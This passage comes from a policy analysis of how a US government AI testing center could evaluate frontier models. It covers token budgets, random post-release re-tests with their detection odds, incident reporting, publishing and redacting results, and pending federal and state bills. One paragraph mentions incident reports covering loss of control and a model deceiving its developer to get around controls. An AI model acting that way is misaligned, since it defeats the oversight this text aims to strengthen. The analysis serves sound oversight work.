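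The second option gets expensive quickly. UK AISI gave models 100 million tokens for each attempt at its cyber ranges. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt costs $1,000, and ten attempts at each of two ranges cost $20,000. Testing 20 versions this way, each with safeguards on and off, would cost $800,000. With ten times as many tokens, it would cost $8 million, most of the $10 million that ABC News reported as the US center's annual allocation. Developers could supply the computing for free, but they would then have some influence over how extensively the government could test their models.

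A sensible compromise is to give every model a standard token budget and the two or three most capable a much larger one. The tester should also record scores at intervals, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, so that readers don't mistake a newer model's larger budget for greater skill. If a model is still improving when the tokens run out, the report should call the result a lower bound. If outsiders get much better results from the model within weeks of its release, the standard budget was too small.

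### Step 7: Re-test a random sample after release

Once models are in use, the tester can check whether its results still apply by re-testing some of them. Suppose developers release 20 versions in a year, and four differ materially from what the center tested. The center draws five at random. The chance that the first one drawn is among the 16 that match is 16/20. If it is, the chance for the second is 15/19, and so on. The chance that all five match is

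16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 28%

so the center has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the four. The other entries in this table come from the same calculation:

| Versions re-tested | If 1 of 20 differs | If 2 differ | If 4 differ | If 8 differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 28% | 51% | 81% |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 72% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 96% | over 99.9% |

With four mismatches, three re-tests have about a 50% chance of finding at least one, and ten will almost certainly find one. A single mismatch is hard to find at any affordable sample size. The table also shows that a clean result proves little. Five clean re-tests can't confidently rule out even eight mismatches among the 20 versions, because five random re-tests would miss all eight about 5% of the time.

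This depends on the draw being random. If developers choose the five and know which versions have changed, they can pick five of the 16 that match, and the chance of finding a mismatch is zero. A right to exclude four versions from the draw, perhaps on grounds of confidentiality, would have the same effect. Even developers who aren't trying to hide anything could skew the sample by offering their best-documented products, which are the least likely to have changed without notice. The center could avoid arguments about favoritism by closing the list of versions before drawing the sample with numbers from a public lottery.

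Random sampling may miss a product that half the country uses. The center could always re-test the two most popular versions and draw the other three from the remaining 18. If all four mismatches were among those 18, its chance of finding at least one would fall from 72% to 55%, but random selection could no longer cause it to miss a mismatch in either of the two most popular versions.

The figures also assume that a re-test always detects a real difference. If it detects one only half the time, five re-tests have about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four. Re-tests would be especially likely to miss behavior that appears only under unusual conditions.

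That is a good reason to also compare test results with incidents. The July FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical safety incidents, which include loss of control and, in serious cases, a model deceiving its developer outside an evaluation to get around controls. Raw counts can mislead. Twelve incidents in 10 million agent sessions is a rate of 1.2 per million, while three in 100,000 is 30 per million, so the model with fewer reports may be much worse. Companies that search their records carefully will also find more incidents. An incident in a model that tested well is strong evidence that the test missed something, but finding no incidents is weak evidence that the test was right.

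### Step 8: Publish coverage, refusals and results

For each version, the register should publicly show whether the government asked to test it, whether the developer agreed (and its reason if it didn't), who ran the test and when, and the main result. It should also give the number of findings withheld and the reason for withholding each one.

A classified annex could hold descriptions of working attacks, the names of programs with unfixed flaws, and the text of any tasks the center wants to reuse. The center could release the material on flaws once developers have fixed them.

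Withholding a bare score is harder to justify. Developers advertise their models' abilities at launch, so a government score for a released model would add little to what criminals already know about which models are most worth stealing or jailbreaking. The argument for secrecy is stronger for internal models, whose abilities outsiders may not know about. For those, the center could publish only the number it had tested.

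The July FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their own reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each ground is reasonable, but together they could justify redacting almost any embarrassing result. Someone outside the testing body therefore needs to read both the full and redacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports, and state publicly whether the redacted version is a fair summary. That reader would need a security clearance for classified material. Congressional staff or an inspector general could do the review.

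### What the pending proposals would change

None of the three bills is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They disagree about who should examine the models, as do a state law and an outside proposal:

| Proposal | Status, early December 2026 | Who examines models or developers | When |
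|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised since July | Licensed private verifiers | Continuously, for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Private verifiers | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use or release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Independent auditors | Every year from 2028 |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Proposal | Federally funded research centers | During the review under the June order |

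The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make the tests representative, since it covers models that companies use only internally. Evaluators working inside a company could also run secret tasks without moving the model's weights, but the government would have to rotate them because they might come to see things the company's way after a few years. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections. As Hashim and colleagues note, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost at once.

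FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, and FRONTIER would have each of the largest developers hire its own. Sexton warns that verifiers paid by the companies they audit could become rubber stamps. Letting developers choose their verifier would also create a selection effect, because a developer that can't choose which version to submit could still choose a lenient verifier. FRONTIER provides for an annual government report on verifiers' independence, which might reveal such choices after a few years. It would be simpler for the regulator to assign verifiers at random and set their fees. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do the work itself faster and more independently.

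The definition of catastrophic risk in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would also affect how verifiers have to test. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so showing that a model can explain how to make a dangerous substance would not be enough. Verifiers would need to compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary sources, which takes volunteers and a good deal of time.

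Companies have objected to some of this. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted criticism of an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded FRONTIER. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

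Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an annual audit of a company does not test each model, and a developer that releases a new version every two months would release about six between audits. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden such state rules, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

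The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change to the hacking review that President Trump's June order created. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. They don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, but they would be less clearly independent of the administration, since the Defense Department would appoint them. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The plan would add some time and expense to a review that lasts at most 30 days, and developers could still choose not to take part.

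FRONTIER's section-by-section summary does not mention registered tests, reserve tasks, elicitation budgets or random re-tests. Regulators should probably settle those details, because a token budget written into a statute could be out of date before the law took effect.

### Steps that need no new law

The center could, on its own authority, register its tests, keep a reserve of tasks and publish its elicitation budget, since all three concern its own conduct. It could re-test any open-weight model, and any product with public accounts, without asking Congress. It could also start a register from public information, which would cover most released models but few internal ones. It could add hashes, notice of changes and limits on attempts to the testing agreements when it next renegotiates them.

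The center could also publish results for released American models without a new law, as far as the agreements with their developers allow. The administration would only have to reverse its June instruction to the center. Federal agencies could require testing as a condition of buying AI.

Congress would have to act before the center could test a closed model against its developer's wishes, inspect an internal model without permission or demand usage figures. It would also have to provide more money. Sexton puts the center's budget at $15 million, 50% more than the Associated Press figure that ABC News published, and wants at least $100 million a year, somewhat more than UK AISI receives. On either budget estimate, the center can't carry out all eight steps for every frontier model, so it should begin with the register of tests, which costs almost nothing, and a few random re-tests of the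 models people use most.
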